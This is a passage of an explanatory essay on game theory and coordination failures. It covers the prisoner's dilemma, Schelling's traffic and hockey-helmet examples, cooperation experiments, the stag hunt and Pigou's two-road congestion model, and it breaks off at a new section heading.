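# Selfishness as local versus global optimisation: the prisoner's dilemma, road widening, the zipper merge and other coordination failures

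## Self-interest, equilibrium and the best outcome for all

In ordinary speech, calling people selfish means that they put their own interests ahead of other people's when they ought not to. Game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose, describes much of the same behaviour as a problem of combined choices. Each person chooses well for themselves, given the rules and what everyone else is doing, but the result is worse for all of them than one they could have reached together. Economists and game theorists have found this pattern in arms races, overgrazed pastures and whaling, and very often in traffic, where strangers delay each other every day and engineers can measure the delay.

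Traffic also shows how the two descriptions conflict. When a sign announces that a lane will close a mile ahead, most drivers move over at once, while a few stay in the emptying lane, pass dozens of cars and merge at the end. The American journalist Tom Vanderbilt always used to move over early, and in an interview published by his publisher, Penguin Random House (2009), he recalls thinking of the others as "selfish jerks". One day, approaching the Pulaski Skyway in New Jersey, he stayed in the closing lane. He felt guilty and asked an internet forum whether he had done wrong. The radio station WFAE published a passage from his book *Traffic* as an *Excerpt* (2008), which describes the replies. One camp thought early mergers virtuous and late mergers "arrogant louts". A somewhat smaller camp answered that late mergers helped everybody by using the road's full capacity, and that early mergers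 did harm by being polite. Hardly anyone in either camp cited a traffic law or a measurement.

Vanderbilt sided with the late mergers. He later told Spitznagel, in *It Isn’t Cutting in Line*, that drivers bring the idea of queue-jumping from everyday life into traffic, where the rules are different. The blog post *Solving Selfish Merge, again*, a response to his book, objects that even if late merging speeds up the traffic as a whole, the driver who cuts in still pushes everybody back one place in order to gain many. People use the word "selfish" to complain both about how many cars get through the bottleneck in an hour and about who gets through first, which are separate matters.

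### The vocabulary of games

Ice hockey in 1969 illustrates almost every term the analysis needs. The economist Thomas Schelling's 1973 article on either-or choices, *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, begins with a Newsweek report on why professional players still didn't wear helmets after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins was hit on the head with a stick. Many players believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he didn't wear one because "the other guys don't". If the league required helmets, he added, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind".

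In game theory, a player is anyone whose choice helps to settle the outcome, as each skater's does here. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. A skater who thinks a helmet slows him down would most like to be the only one bareheaded, so that outcome gets a 4. Everyone in helmets gets a 3, everyone bareheaded a 2, and being the only one in a helmet a 1. The numbers show only the order of his preferences, which can reflect anything he cares about, including his opponents' safety, so a person who maximises a payoff need not be selfish in the ordinary sense.

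A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. With the ranking above, going bareheaded is dominant: it gives a player 4 instead of 3 when the others wear helmets, and 2 instead of 1 when they do not. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no one can do better by changing only their own choice, and everyone going bareheaded is one. According to a column from the American Mathematical Society, John Nash showed in 1951 that every game in which each player has a finite number of actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random among their actions. An equilibrium need not be good for the players. Schelling (1978), in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, illustrates this with a hanged man, whose body is in equilibrium once it stops swinging.

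A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. Putting the whole league in helmets would be one, since every skater would go from 2 to 3. An externality is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people other than the chooser, such as the disadvantage a bareheaded skater imposes on an opponent wearing a helmet. In a social dilemma, everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each person does better by not cooperating. Helmets present a social dilemma as long as players leave them off to gain an edge. The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known two-person version.

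A coordination game has two or more equilibria, and each player wants to match what the others do. Two people who meet in a corridor, for example, need to pass on the same side and do not much care which. Wearing helmets can be a game of this kind. A skater who goes bareheaded only because he fears ridicule would happily wear a helmet once the others did, so if all the skaters share this motive, everyone wearing a helmet is also an equilibrium. The league could then require helmets for a season, drop the rule and expect the helmets to stay on. If skaters go bareheaded for a competitive edge, the rule has to stay and be enforced, because every skater would still like to be the exception. Newsweek's report mentioned both motives, and a spectator could not have told from the bare heads which of them was at work.

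"The best outcome for all" is ambiguous. The American Mathematical Society's column distinguishes two ways of scoring an outcome for a group. The utilitarian measure adds up everybody's payoffs, while the egalitarian measure counts only the payoff of the person who does worst. A Pareto improvement cannot lower either score, but many changes that raise the total are not Pareto improvements. If late merging shortened the average trip but delayed some early-merging drivers by a few minutes, the total would improve and those drivers would still have reason to complain.

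### Two meanings of local optimisation

In mathematics and computing, local optimisation usually means a search that stops too soon. A walker in fog who wants to reach the highest point in the district, and who always steps uphill, will stop at the first summit she reaches, which may be a foothill. She has one aim and one landscape, and she lacks only information. A map would solve her problem, as would a willingness to go down for a while and try elsewhere.

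The bareheaded skater, by contrast, is at the highest peak of his own payoff, not a minor one, given what the others are doing. The same is true of every other skater. Each player has his own payoff landscape, and his choices raise or lower the payoffs of the others. The optimisation is local in the sense that each player considers only his own payoff, even if he has compared every option open to him.

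That is why better reasoning by each person does not help. A skater can know all the payoffs, see that he too would prefer a league in helmets, and still conclude correctly that wearing a helmet alone would leave him worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the general conditions: what each member of a group receives depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member probably loses more by contributing than he gains, and one member's decision has little effect on anyone else's. Someone in that position who leaves the work to others has not miscalculated. Resolve does not reliably help either. After seeing Green's injury, fellow player Don Awrey announced that he would start wearing a helmet and did not care what anybody said, but Schelling notes that viewers of the Boston television channel knew he wore none.

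The two meanings are most alike in coordination games. Schelling imagines neighbours who each need 100 watts to read by. Each owns a 60-watt bulb, and each neighbour's bulb is worth half as much as one's own. If they live in a circle and all the lamps are on, everyone has 60 + 30 + 30 = 120 watts and can read. If all the lamps are off, a person who switches on alone has only 60 watts, cannot read, and may as well switch off again. The dark circle is much like the walker's foothill. Everyone would prefer to have all the lamps on, and a single announcement ("lamps on at eight") would be enough to get them on. They would then stay on, since anyone who switched off would be down to 60 watts and unable to read. A similar announcement about helmets would not work on skaters who want the edge, because each would hope that the others obeyed it while he went without.

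### The mattress and the baker

Platt's 1973 article *Social Traps* retells an example from Schelling. On a summer Sunday evening, thousands of cars are returning from Cape Cod on a two-lane road when a mattress falls unnoticed from the roof of a station wagon into the northbound lane. Each northbound driver waits for a gap in the southbound traffic and steers round the mattress. The queue grows miles long, but nobody moves it out of the road.

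When a mattress is lying in the road, drivers far back in the queue do not know what is holding them up. Drivers who have reached it have already waited so long that they will not give up several more minutes, at some risk to themselves, to drag it away. Drivers who have passed it have no further reason to care. Suppose that moving the mattress takes three minutes and would spare each of the next two hundred cars five minutes. One person's three minutes would then save other people a thousand minutes, but would save that person nothing, because a driver who is close enough to move the mattress can also drive past it.

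Moving it is not quite a Pareto improvement, since the driver who does so loses three minutes. It would become one if the two hundred drivers behind each gave him a coin, and most of them would think the coin well spent. But strangers in separate cars, who meet once and cannot talk, have no way to make that bargain. According to Econlib's *Thomas Schelling*, his general explanation for problems like congestion is that it is too difficult to enter into an exchange. The entry also gives his example of drivers who slow down to look at an accident on the other side of the road. If three hundred drivers each slow by three seconds, the delay reaches fifteen minutes. A driver who has waited the fifteen minutes feels entitled to a three-second look, which adds three seconds to the wait of everyone behind her.

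Adam Smith famously argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that people get their dinner because the butcher and the baker look after their own interests, and that a merchant who intends only his own gain may serve the public better than if he had set out to. *Tipping Points*, an essay on Schelling's ideas, places Smith with David Hume in a Scottish tradition which held that institutions nobody designed often work better than designed ones. On this view, selfish choices frequently add up to a good outcome, and the mattress is an exception that needs explaining.

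Whether self-interest serves or harms everyone depends largely on whether the person who makes a choice bears the losses it causes. A baker who wastes flour has to buy more, and the hours he spends baking are his own. He sells a loaf only if the price covers his costs, and a customer buys it only if it is worth more to her than the price. Everyone affected by the deal has agreed to it. Schelling observes that economics deals mainly with transactions of this sort, and he calls the working free market a "special case" of voluntary exchange. A rival baker who lost the sale may feel affected, but Schelling answers that he is wishing for a transaction that did not occur, not objecting to one that did. The driver who leaves the mattress in the road, by contrast, bears none of the thousand minutes of delay that his choice causes the cars behind. The same person, with the same motive, can be in either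 position. Smith knew about the second kind of case. He left to the state those public works whose profit could never repay a private builder, though they might repay a great society many times over.

### Three claims

Anyone who says that selfishness is really local optimisation is making three separate claims, and each could be true without the others.

Selfish motives need not be bad. The skater wants to win, and the driver at the mattress is tired and perhaps has children in the back. Platt writes that many of the most troublesome social problems are made difficult "not by stupidity or avarice or immorality" but by conflict between short-run or private rewards and long-run or collective ones. One can test this case by case by asking what the person gains by the choice and whether a decent person would want it.

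An innocent motive does not make blame misplaced, since a tired driver may still owe the people behind him three minutes. Platt's own cases differ on this point. He argues that no single owner does anything wrong on an overgrazed common, because the same number of cows per owner would be harmless if there were fewer owners. In the mattress case, one identifiable person could solve the whole problem but drives on. Schelling does not dismiss blame entirely either. He calls human nature "easily blamed" and "less pertinent than social organization", which still leaves it some pertinence.

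Schelling (1974), in *On the Ecology of Micromotives*, argues that changing the rules works better than changing people, using the traffic signal as his example. Before signals, self-discipline and good will could not sort out a busy crossing. Courteous travellers lost time waiting for each other, and some travellers collided because they wrongly thought it was their turn. The signal settled whose turn it was without making anyone kinder. Once travellers were used to it, crossing against the light meant driving into a stream of people who were confidently coming through, so the rule largely enforced itself.

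Platt has anecdotal evidence on the other side. When he told an Englishman the mattress story, the man replied that any Englishman in the queue would have got out and moved it, because the English learn in childhood to take the lead in such cases. In Utah, Platt rode up an icy mountain road in a caravan of fourteen cars, most of them carrying Mormon students, and the whole line stopped several times so that the men could push a car that had lost its grip. Their upbringing led them to help without any rule requiring it. But Platt adds that people become less willing as the difficulty or danger grows, and that one or two high-minded owners who keep their cows at home will not save a common. Character can help a good deal where one volunteer is enough, but much less where nearly everyone has to change at once.

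Rules seldom suit everybody. Schelling concedes that under some collective bargains, certain people gain too little to make up for what they give up. The hockey league had an unusually easy case, if the player who talked to Newsweek was right that nobody would have minded a rule.

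## The prisoner's dilemma

In January 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested whether real people end up at a Nash equilibrium. Both were mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that studied military strategy. They designed a game whose only equilibrium paid both players badly, and persuaded two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, to play it a hundred times in a row. The players learned each other's choices as they went along but had no other contact.

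In each round a player could cooperate, which helped the other man, or defect, which helped himself. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) gives the payoffs. If both cooperated, Alchian earned half a penny and Williams a penny. If both defected, Alchian earned nothing and Williams half a penny. If only one defected, he earned a penny if he was Alchian or two if he was Williams, and the other man lost a penny. Each man therefore earned more in any round by defecting, whatever the other did. If both had played the equilibrium and defected in every round, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, Alchian would have earned 50 cents and Williams a dollar.

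They finished in between, Alchian with 40 cents and Williams with 65. According to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, Alchian cooperated in 68 rounds and Williams in 78. Together with the earnings, those figures imply that both men cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14, while Alchian defected alone 18 times and Williams 8 times. Rosser (2013) recounts that Williams was the first to try cooperating and that Alchian was slow to follow. Alchian still defected occasionally because he resented earning less than Williams, and Williams would punish him in the next round. After one of these defections, Williams wrote "The stinker" in his log. Both men cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both did in round 100.

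Flood and Dresher took this as evidence that people do not settle on Nash equilibria. In *Some Experimental Games*, Flood (1958) proposed adding a principle of splitting the difference to the theory. Nash disagreed, in comments that the two experimenters printed without changing their minds. He wrote that a hundred rounds between the same two people are one long game, since each can respond to what the other did before. Constant defection is still the only exact equilibrium. But if each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever, their strategies are very nearly an equilibrium, and Nash expected people to approximate this, with some aggression towards the end. He was surprised by how little the players had cooperated: "One would have thought them more rational." This is hard to reconcile with a story Rosser repeats, in which Nash was so upset by the players' failure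 to defect every time that he turned away from game theory.

The story of the prisoners came a few months later, when Albert Tucker, Nash's supervisor at Princeton, made it up to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. The economist Eric Rasmusen (2005), who traced Tucker's handout with his help, lists it under the title "A Two-Person Dilemma" and dates it to May 1950. Tucker often gets the credit for the name "prisoner's dilemma" too, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the phrase does not occur in the original handout and first appeared in print in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

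In the encyclopedia's version, a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only of possessing firearms, and they receive token sentences. Staying silent counts as cooperating, since it helps the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

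### A single round

The usual textbook payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each cell below, Row's payoff comes first and Column's second.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row should therefore defect whatever Column does, which makes defecting his dominant strategy. The same reasoning applies to Column, so two players who both reason correctly get 1 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had cooperated. Row needs to know only his own payoffs to reach this conclusion, not what Column wants or will do.

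A player who defects gains less than the other player loses. If Column cooperates, Row gains 2 points by defecting and Column loses 3. If Column defects, Row gains 1 point by defecting and Column loses 4. When both defect, each therefore loses more from the other's defection than they gain from their own. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, but moving there from an outcome in which one player exploits the other is not, because the exploiter would drop from 5 points to 3.

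The standard letters for the payoffs are T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). A game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Defection is dominant because T > R and P > S, and mutual defection is worse for both players than mutual cooperation because R > P. For repeated games, most authors also require 2R > T + S, which holds here because 6 > 5. If T were 7, two players could take turns exploiting each other and each average 3.5 per round, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating, so it would be unclear which pattern counted as cooperation.

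Ordinary trade can also be a prisoner's dilemma. The encyclopedia describes Bill, who has a blue cap but prefers red, and Rose, who has a red cap but prefers blue. Each would rather have two caps than one. Whether or not Rose hands hers over, Bill does better by keeping his own, and the same goes for Rose, so both keep the cap they like less. Adam Smith's bargain between a baker and a customer works because neither can easily walk off with both the loaf and the money. The law, the shop counter and the hope of repeat business have already dealt with the dilemma.

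### More than two players

Suppose four neighbours each have $10 and can put it into a common fund. An organiser doubles whatever the fund holds and divides it equally among all four, whether they paid in or not. If everyone contributes, each ends up with $20. If no one does, each keeps $10. But when a neighbour contributes, her $10 becomes $20 and only a quarter of that, $5, comes back to her, so she is $5 better off keeping her money whatever the others do. With a hundred neighbours she would get back 20 cents. In general, if the organiser multiplies the fund by m and there are n players, holding back is the dominant strategy whenever m is less than n, and everyone gains if all contribute whenever m is more than 1.

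If a single neighbour holds back, she ends up with $25 and the other three with $15 each. She is riding free on them, but they still have more than the $10 each would have had without the fund. In the two-person game, by contrast, a lone defector leaves the other player with 0, less than the 1 each gets if both defect. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls someone who does this a foul dealer. His example is a lawless world in which everyone agrees to disarm and one person secretly keeps his weapons.

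Many situations that writers describe as prisoner's dilemmas for large groups do not quite fit this pattern. The best known is the "tragedy of the commons", which the ecologist Garrett Hardin described in 1968. Each herdsman receives all the income from an extra cow but bears only a small part of the damage to the shared pasture, so the herds grow until the pasture fails. The total benefit is greatest when a moderate number of cows graze, so a rule that kept all the cattle at home would go too far. Roads are similar, since they are useful only if some people drive on them.

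In other cases a group needs a fixed number of people to act, and any extra effort is wasted. When that number is small, game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Each member would rather someone else did the job, but would do it himself if he knew that nobody else would. The driver who reaches the mattress on the Cape Cod road has less reason to act, because he gains nothing by moving it even if nobody else will. In some many-player dilemmas the choices are routes, as in the network from the American Mathematical Society's column where a new road slows every driver.

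### Players who care about each other

Like the skater's payoffs, those in the matrix need not be selfish. Suppose two hospital directors care only about their patients, and their region has too few nurses. Each can offer a bonus to lure nurses from the other hospital. If both do, the nurses stay where they are and both hospitals have less money for medicine. The payoffs could be numbers of patients cured, and the directors would still face a prisoner's dilemma because each wants to help different patients.

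Caring about the other player changes the game, but how much depends on the strength of the concern. To model this, we can treat 5, 3, 1 and 0 as amounts of money and let each player value an outcome as his own money plus *a* times the other's, where *a* is between 0 and 1. A player with *a* = 0 is indifferent to the other player, and one with *a* = 1 values the other's money as much as his own.

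Against a defector, cooperating gives him 0 and the other player 5, which he values at 5a. Defecting gives each player 1, which is worth 1 + a to him. Cooperating is better when 5a > 1 + a, that is, when a > 1/4.

Suppose a player gives his own payoff a weight of 1 and the other player's a weight of a. If the other player cooperates, cooperating gives them 3 each, which is worth 3 + 3a to him. Defecting gives him 5 and the other player nothing, which is worth 5 to him. Cooperating is therefore better only when 3 + 3a > 5, or a > 2/3.

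Below 1/4 the game remains a prisoner's dilemma, and above 2/3 cooperation is dominant. In between, each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If a = 1/2, the payoffs become these:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

This is the game of Chicken, named after two drivers who speed towards each other. Swerving corresponds to cooperating. Each driver would most like the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. The game has two equilibria in fixed choices, and in each one player gives way and the other takes advantage. Two people who value each other's money at half their own can therefore still end up with one taking 5 and the other nothing.

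If the players have no way to settle who gives way, they may choose at random. In the equilibrium where they do, each cooperates two-thirds of the time and earns about 2.6 on average, compared with 1 for two players who are indifferent to each other and 3 for two who always cooperate. Moderate altruism therefore removes most of the loss, but the players still disagree over who should be generous.

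The range in which this happens depends on the payoffs. If T were 4 and S were −1, with R and P unchanged, cooperating would be the better reply to a cooperator when a was above 1/4, but the better reply to a defector only when a was above 2/3. Two players with a between those values would want to match each other instead of doing the opposite, and the game would have one equilibrium with both cooperating and one with both defecting.

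When a choice affects many people, even a little concern for them can be enough to change it. Moving the mattress would take the driver three minutes and save others a thousand. If he expects nobody behind him to stop, he should move it if he values a stranger's minute at more than 0.3 per cent of his own.

### Are the payoffs already moral?

The economist Ken Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, thinks the prisoner's dilemma deserves little of the attention philosophers have given it. In the modern theory, a payoff records only what a person would choose, so it already reflects everything he cares about, including kindness, promises and a dislike of cheating. Putting a 5 above a 3 in Row's column of payoffs means that Row would defect if he knew Column would cooperate. Putting a 1 above a 0 means that he would also defect if he knew Column would defect. Someone who would defect in either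 case will defect when he does not know which case he is in. This is the whole analysis, and Binmore calls it trivial. A person who cooperates out of love or duty doesn't refute it, because the matrix gave him the wrong payoffs. With the correct payoffs, the example with a = 1/2 is a game of Chicken.

Critics object that this makes the theory empty, because if every cooperator turns out to have been playing some other game, no observation could count against the claim that people defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Binmore's side can accept that, but we then learn nothing about people from the claim until someone finds out their payoffs, and an experimenter controls only the money. Alchian's resentment at earning less than Williams affected how he played, but the payoff table listed only the pennies each player would earn.

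Another reply is that the players' choices are not independent. My accomplice is probably much like me, so if I decide to stay silent, that is evidence that he will too. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose he makes the same choice as I do with probability q. Cooperating then brings 3q on average and defecting brings 5 − 4q, so cooperating looks better once q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Those who reject this argument answer that my choice does not cause his, so whatever he has decided, I still do better by defecting. Decision theorists have the same unsettled dispute about Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already filled or left empty a closed box according to what he expects you to choose. Binmore rejects the related appeal to Kant's categorical imperative, which he compares to his mother's question, "Suppose everybody behaved like that?", because one person's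 behaving like that will not make everybody do so.

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier used the game to argue that morality can be in a person's interest. The payoffs in his argument measure how well a person fares, which is separate from how he chooses. If people can partly see each other's intentions, someone known to be disposed to cooperate with fellow cooperators and defect against everyone else will get offers of cooperation that a known opportunist never gets. The weakness is that once the other player has committed himself, the cooperator would still gain by breaking his word, and an observer may wonder why anyone should expect him to keep it. The argument is strongest for people who cannot easily fake their character and for firms or governments that have to deliberate in public, and weaker for strangers who cannot see each other's faces.

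Binmore's point also weakens the usual excuse for defectors. When the numbers are money, defecting is dominant only for a player who gives the other less than a quarter of the weight he gives himself. Saying that someone "was only in a prisoner's dilemma" therefore assumes that he cared little about the person he harmed. That may be true, and may even be reasonable between strangers, but the sums of money alone cannot show it.

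### When the game goes on

In his comments, Nash sketched a remedy based on retaliation. Suppose that after each round two players will meet again with a fixed probability d. Each plays the strategy game theorists call Grim, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for ever.

A player who cooperates throughout expects 3 in this round, 3d from the next, 3d² from the one after and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). A player who defects now gets 5, and after that only 1 a round, since the other will never cooperate again. That adds up to 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating pays at least as well when

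3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d),

which simplifies to 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, and so to d ≥ 1/2. With these payoffs, two entirely self-interested players can keep cooperating if there is at least an even chance of another round. In general d must be at least (T − R)/(T − P), so a larger temptation calls for a longer future. Some people have explained in this way why villagers are more courteous than city dwellers, and why customers leave better tips in restaurants near home.

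The argument for cooperation fails if both players know which round is last. Both will defect in that round, since no one can retaliate afterwards. They then have nothing to protect in the round before, so they will defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real players seldom follow it that far. Alchian and Williams followed it for about two rounds. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, because a slight suspicion that the other player might reciprocate is enough to make early cooperation worthwhile even for a calculating player.

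When the players don't know which round will be the last, the repeated game has many equilibria. Permanent mutual defection is one, however likely another round is, and countless mixtures of cooperation and defection can be equilibria too. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible for self-interested people but doesn't guarantee it.

In the early 1980s the American political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, to find out which strategies do well in practice. Each program played every other. Tit for Tat won, a program that cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the results and ran a second tournament with 63 entries, and Tit for Tat won again. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it never defected first, retaliated at once, forgave soon and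 was easy to understand.

Later work has undermined much of this. In 2005, when researchers repeated the contest under conditions close to Axelrod's, Tit for Tat came fourteenth out of fifty, and the top two programs were far more complicated. When others reran his first tournament with the same programs, but split them into groups whose winners met in a final, the programs that had originally come second and sixth finished ahead of Tit for Tat. Changing the payoffs can also change the ranking, even if the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. In a review of Axelrod's work, Binmore credits him as a pioneer in studying how populations settle on one equilibrium among many, but rejects his claims for Tit for Tat. The modest result that cooperation can benefit players in a repeated game has held up best. Which strategy does best depends on the other strategies being played.

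### What people do in experiments

In laboratory experiments, people play the prisoner's dilemma for money, which shows how often they cooperate when defecting would earn them more. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants to explain why some found much more cooperation than others. An earlier version of the paper defines risk as the percentage a player loses by cooperating with a defector, and temptation as the percentage a player gains by defecting on a cooperator. Differences in risk best explained differences in cooperation in games played once, while differences in temptation best explained them in games with a fixed number of rounds. Women cooperated more than the average man when the risk was low and less when it was high. In a post for the London School of Economics, Mengel concludes that policymakers would do better to make cooperating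 less risky, for example through information campaigns or direct payments, than to reduce the temptation to defect.

*Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2020) reports an experiment with the opposite result. The researchers used one-shot games and varied the risk, the temptation and the gain from mutual cooperation independently. Temptation had the largest effect. It discouraged cooperation directly and also made people expect less cooperation from their opponents. Risk had no significant effect. Because the three features were varied separately, this is better evidence about causes than a comparison between studies that differ in many ways at once, although Mengel's data cover far more variety. If risk deters people from cooperating, compensating those who cooperate alone would help, but if temptation does, fining defectors would do more good.

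Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) studied games without a known end in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2018. They pooled the raw data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. After every round, a random draw decided whether a pair would play another. Subjects played several of these repeated games in a row, so the economists could see how experience affected them. Two-thirds of the choices came from experiments that one or both economists had run, but the main results hold without those.

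Experience mattered a great deal. The table shows their estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round, for one set of payoffs.

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 per cent | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| About 90 per cent | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners cooperate about half the time and take little notice of the future. With practice they learn to defect when the game is likely to stop and to cooperate when it is likely to go on. This explains why the earliest such experiments, in the late 1970s and early 1980s, found weak results, since each subject played only one repeated game under each set of conditions. Practice does not eliminate cooperation in pure one-shot games, where between 5 and 42 per cent of subjects, depending on the payoffs, still cooperated in their seventh game.

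The theory of retaliation predicted behaviour fairly well. In the seventh game, 49 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round where Grim could sustain cooperation, and 14 per cent where it could not. But cooperation varied widely even where Grim could sustain it. When the chance of another round was 87.5 per cent, 86 per cent of subjects cooperated under one set of payoffs and about a third under another, in which a lone cooperator lost about ten times as much.

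Dal Bó and Fréchette explain this by the players' uncertainty about each other. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 50 per cent chance that the game continues after each round, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player should cooperate only if he is certain that the other will play Grim rather than always defect. At a 60 per cent chance of continuing, he needs to think Grim only as likely as constant defection, and at 75 per cent, a one-in-five chance that the other plays Grim is enough. Cooperation became common only when it was worthwhile for players with serious doubts about their partners.

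Whether people can decline to play also matters. In experiments by the social scientists John Orbell and Robyn Dawes, subjects who could decline earned more on average than those who had to play. Orbell and Dawes favour the explanation that people expect others to act as they would themselves, so those who mean to cooperate join in, while those who mean to defect expect defection and stay out. A shopper has this protection because he can go to another baker, but a driver in a traffic jam cannot choose the cars around him. The name an experimenter gives the game can also change how often people cooperate.

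Larger groups generally cooperate less. Martinez-Martinez and Normann varied the number of players in experiments while keeping the conditions for a cooperative equilibrium the same. They attribute the remaining effect of group size to the greater risk of relying on many other people. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory, Wolitzky (2022) emphasises who meets whom, what people know about each other's past conduct, and which rewards and punishments they can use. All of these are unfavourable on a busy road, where drivers seldom meet the same car again, know nothing of its history and can do little more than sound the horn.

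### The assurance game

If R is larger than T, a player no longer gains by defecting against a cooperator, and the game becomes an assurance game, also called the stag hunt after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. A hunter gets 4 if both hunt the stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for hunting the stag alone.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
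|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are both equilibria here, since neither hunter would gain by switching alone. A hunter who isn't sure of his partner should join the stag hunt only if he thinks there is more than a three-in-four chance that his partner will turn up, because the stag hunt is worth 4 to him if his partner comes and nothing otherwise, while hares are worth a certain 3. Both may therefore hunt hares even though both would prefer the stag and neither wants to take advantage of the other.

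As with the bareheaded skaters, an outsider could not tell this game from a prisoner's dilemma by watching, but the two need different remedies. Letting one hunter move first solves the hunters' problem. If Row visibly sets off after the stag, Column's best reply is to follow, and Row knows this, so Row can safely go. Moving first does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, as David Hume saw two centuries before Flood and Dresher. He describes two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by helping each other, but the farmer whose corn ripens second would have to help first, and he expects no help in return, so neither helps and both lose their harvests. The farmers need an enforceable contract or the prospect of many more harvests together.

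In Chicken, both players know that one of them should give way, but a promise to be considerate doesn't settle which. They need a rule for taking turns, which a traffic signal provides. Fines can work in all these games if they are large enough, but in an assurance game they are an unnecessary expense, because people will cooperate once they know that others will.

Repetition can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, the chance of another round is 75 per cent, and each player either follows Grim or always defects. Two Grim players expect 12 each in total, and two defectors expect 4 each. When a Grim player meets a defector, the Grim player expects 3 and the defector 8. Each player therefore does best by matching the other, since Grim earns 12 rather than 8 against Grim, and defecting earns 4 rather than 3 against a defector. This means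 that people who expect to deal with each other for a long time mostly need a reason to trust each other. Some of Dal Bó and Fréchette's subjects did not find one, and kept defecting even when the payoffs made mutual cooperation both an equilibrium and the safer choice.

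## Choosing between two roads

A player in the prisoner's dilemma knows which choice helps the other player, but a driver choosing between two roads usually doesn't know which one helps other drivers, because that depends on how many have taken each road. The English economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest case in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), and later writers added numbers to it.

Two roads lead from a suburb to a railway station, and 1,000 drivers make the trip every morning. One road is long but so wide that it never jams, and always takes 60 minutes. The other is short and narrow. It takes 60x minutes when a share x of the drivers uses it, so each car adds 0.06 minutes, or 3.6 seconds, to the trip of everyone else on it.

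The narrow road takes 60 minutes at worst, and less if even one driver stays off it, so nobody has a reason to take the wide one. All 1,000 drivers take the narrow road, and the trip takes each of them 60 minutes, the same as if that road did not exist.

If 500 drivers took each road instead, the wide road would still take 60 minutes, but the narrow one would take 30, for an average of 45. Half the drivers would save half an hour and nobody would arrive later, so the change would be a Pareto improvement.

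No other split gives a lower average. With 800 drivers on the narrow road, it takes 48 minutes, and a driver who switches to it from the wide road saves about 12 minutes. She also adds 3.6 seconds to each of the other 800 trips, a total of 48 minutes. With 500 drivers on the narrow road, she saves about 30 minutes and adds about 30 minutes in total to the others' trips. Switching to the narrow road therefore lowers the total travel time when fewer than 500 drivers are on it and raises the total when more than 500 are.

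This is not a prisoner's dilemma, because even in the best arrangement half the drivers still spend 60 minutes on the wide road and so gain nothing. If all 1,000 drivers took the wide road to be considerate, they would also spend 60 minutes each. As in Chicken, drivers have to make different choices, and nothing in the situation determines who makes which. If drivers took turns, using the narrow road every other day, they would average 45 minutes each, and everybody would gain.

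Some drivers lose much more time than others by leaving the narrow road. When everyone is on it, the first driver to leave loses nothing and saves the other 999 an hour between them. The five-hundredth loses almost 30 minutes. If all drivers value a stranger's minute at a fraction *a* of their own, they stop leaving when the narrow road's share of the traffic has fallen to 1/(1 + *a*). With *a* = 1/4, 80 per cent stay on it and the average trip takes 50.4 minutes, so this modest concern for others removes almost two-thirds of the avoidable delay. In the two-person dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, concern of that strength is the least that could change a player's choice.

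### What selfish drivers minimise

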